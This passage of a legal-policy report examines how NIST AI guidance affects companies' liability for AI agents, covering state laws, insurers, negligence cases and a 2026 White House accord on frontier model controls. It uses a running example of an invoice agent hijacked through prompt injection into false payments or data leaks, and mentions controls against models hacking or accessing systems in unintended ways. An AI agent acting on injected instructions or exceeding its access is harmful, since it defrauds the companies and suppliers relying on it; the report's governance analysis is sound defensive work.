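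The law never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the replacement will apply from January 1, 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Neither law was therefore in force in early December 2026.

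The new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what the legislature removed, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, still recommends following the AI RMF in Colorado but says that doing so is no longer a legal defence there. Companies lose little protection, because the legislature also removed the duty they would have needed the defence for.

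Other states use NIST's documents in narrower laws. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators who let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, taking into account the AI RMF or a similar standard. In December 2023, state insurance regulators published a model bulletin that allows insurers to base their AI programmes on the AI RMF. About half the states had adopted the bulletin by 2025.

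An older Ohio law is in some ways a better model for agents than the Texas act. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against private lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework, and SP 800-53 is on the list. After NIST revises a listed document, companies have a year to conform to the new version. The defence covers only breaches of personal information, so it could help a company whose hijacked agent leaked employees' personal data, but not one whose agent made a false payment or leaked supplier prices.

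### Federal attempts to override state laws

When the Texas governor signed the AI act, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The governor's office acknowledged in the signing message that nobody knew what the final federal law would be. The Senate removed the proposed ban in July 2025.

The Trump administration has kept trying to override state AI laws. GLACIS lists an executive order of December 11, 2025, a Justice Department task force on AI litigation and a White House proposal of March 2026. It points out that only Congress or a court can override a state law, and that neither had done so by June 2026.

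If Congress overrode the Texas act, both its prohibitions and its defence would no longer apply. Depending on the federal law's wording, companies might still face claims under ordinary contract and negligence law, which matter most to a company that uses an AI agent to handle invoices.

### Customers' contracts and public promises

Two companies can make any NIST document binding between themselves by naming it in a contract. More often, a customer sends a supplier a questionnaire before buying. The Cloud Security Alliance published one for AI suppliers in 2025, based on controls it had mapped to the AI RMF and other standards. A small vendor may therefore have to explain its risk management in NIST's terms to win a private customer.

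Banks are likely to ask their suppliers particularly detailed questions. The OCC's framework for bank examiners covers third-party and vendor risk, so an examiner may ask how a bank checked the maker of its agent. The OCC also advises judging an agent by the consequences of its actions, and says a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank would therefore ask about payment limits before asking which framework the supplier follows.

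The OCC's framework puts less pressure on banks than it may seem to, because it does not establish supervisory expectations for them (Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The OCC's executive summary also does not mention NIST, so a supplier cannot assume that following the AI RMF will satisfy a bank.

A company can also create a legal risk by claiming to follow NIST guidance when it doesn't. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds, alleging among other things that it had falsely stated on its website that it followed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but allowed the fraud claims about the website's security statement to continue. The commission dropped the case in November 2025, before any trial. No law had required SolarWinds to use the framework,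 but its statement gave the government grounds to sue. A vendor that advertises its agent as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" should be able to produce evidence for that claim.

### Insurers' conditions

Insurers already enforce security conditions, though the best-known case doesn't involve NIST. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that the company had wrongly said on its application that it used multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation. An insurer could likewise seek to cancel the policy of an applicant that wrongly said a clerk confirms every change of bank details.

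The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, launched in 2025 with its own standard for AI agents, which draws on NIST's AI RMF. It offers insurance to companies whose agents meet the standard. Other insurers have moved towards excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

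There is little public evidence that insurers as a group require the AI RMF or the Profile, although applications and policies are mostly private. Following NIST's guidance also would not settle whether the company with the invoice agent is insured against a fraudulent payment the agent makes. Crime policies often cover such a payment only if someone deceived an employee into making it, and an insurer could argue that an agent isn't an employee. The company should resolve that question with its insurer before a loss.

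### What would a court make of NIST guidance?

In a negligence case, the person who suffered harm must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Either side can use published guidance as evidence of what reasonable care involves, but the court doesn't have to accept it as the standard. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract, so an unpaid supplier would usually rely on the contract instead.

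No court seems to have based a decision about an AI agent on the AI RMF or the Profile. But lawyers can reasonably predict that courts will use these documents, because courts have used other federal guidance in disputes about stolen payments.

In 2010, thieves used the login of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, to send $440,000 from its bank account to Cyprus. Choice Escrow sued its bank, BancorpSouth, and lost in a federal appeals court in 2014. The court used guidance from federal bank regulators to judge whether the bank's security procedures were commercially reasonable. Choice Escrow had also declined dual control, which requires two people to approve each payment, and this counted against it.

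Two years earlier, another federal appeals court had sided with the customer in a similar dispute. Thieves had stolen money from Patco, a construction company, through six payments. The bank's system had flagged each payment as high-risk, but the bank processed them all without warning Patco.

Both courts applied special rules on bank payments rather than general negligence law, and the thieves used stolen logins, not hijacked agents. Still, a company that lets an agent pay bills alone, and turns down dual control so that the agent can work faster, might have to bear the loss from a false invoice. Its position could be worse than Choice Escrow's, because it deliberately gave the agent permission to pay.

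Either side in a lawsuit could cite the Profile. A plaintiff could use MS-2.7-007, on red-teaming with prompt injection, against a company that never tested its agent. The company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack after July 2024, when the Profile was published. But the company might reply that none of the Profile's 212 actions calls for a rule on changed bank accounts.

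The 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that this reply might fail. Two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible anyway because a radio was a cheap and obvious precaution. Requiring a clerk to confirm new bank details also costs very little. Following NIST's guidance is therefore useful evidence of care, but it doesn't guarantee a successful defense, especially where the guidance doesn't cover the danger.

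### The White House accord of September 2026

The latest private commitments are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies that build the leading models signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees them all. The controls should ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.

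The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

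| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract long before anyone examines a model.

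No source shows that the accord or its deadlines draw on a NIST document. Mascellino mentions none in describing the four layers, and the companies are to develop standards and best practices together. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, rather than NIST, are to lead the follow-up work through the accord's working group, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The layers look more like the internal audit, outside audit and board committee that public companies use for their accounts than like the four functions of the AI RMF.

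NIST's work could still play a part later. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period that ends in February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", among other subjects. The companies could also choose to base their January standards on the AI RMF or SP 800-53.

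Some professional auditors want firmer rules for the audits. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells such assessments and could gain from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the question is a good one, because if each company writes its own minimum standards and pays an auditor to confirm that it follows them, companies with clean reports could still differ in how safe they are. NIST's draft index of attacks on agents could at least give auditors a common starting point.

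The accord might indirectly help the company that uses the invoice agent. If its model developer shared the audit results, the company could learn whether the developer tests new versions for hijacking before release. But the commitments concern frontier models and their developers. The company and its vendor would still be responsible for the payment tool, the $5,000 limit and the rule on new bank accounts.
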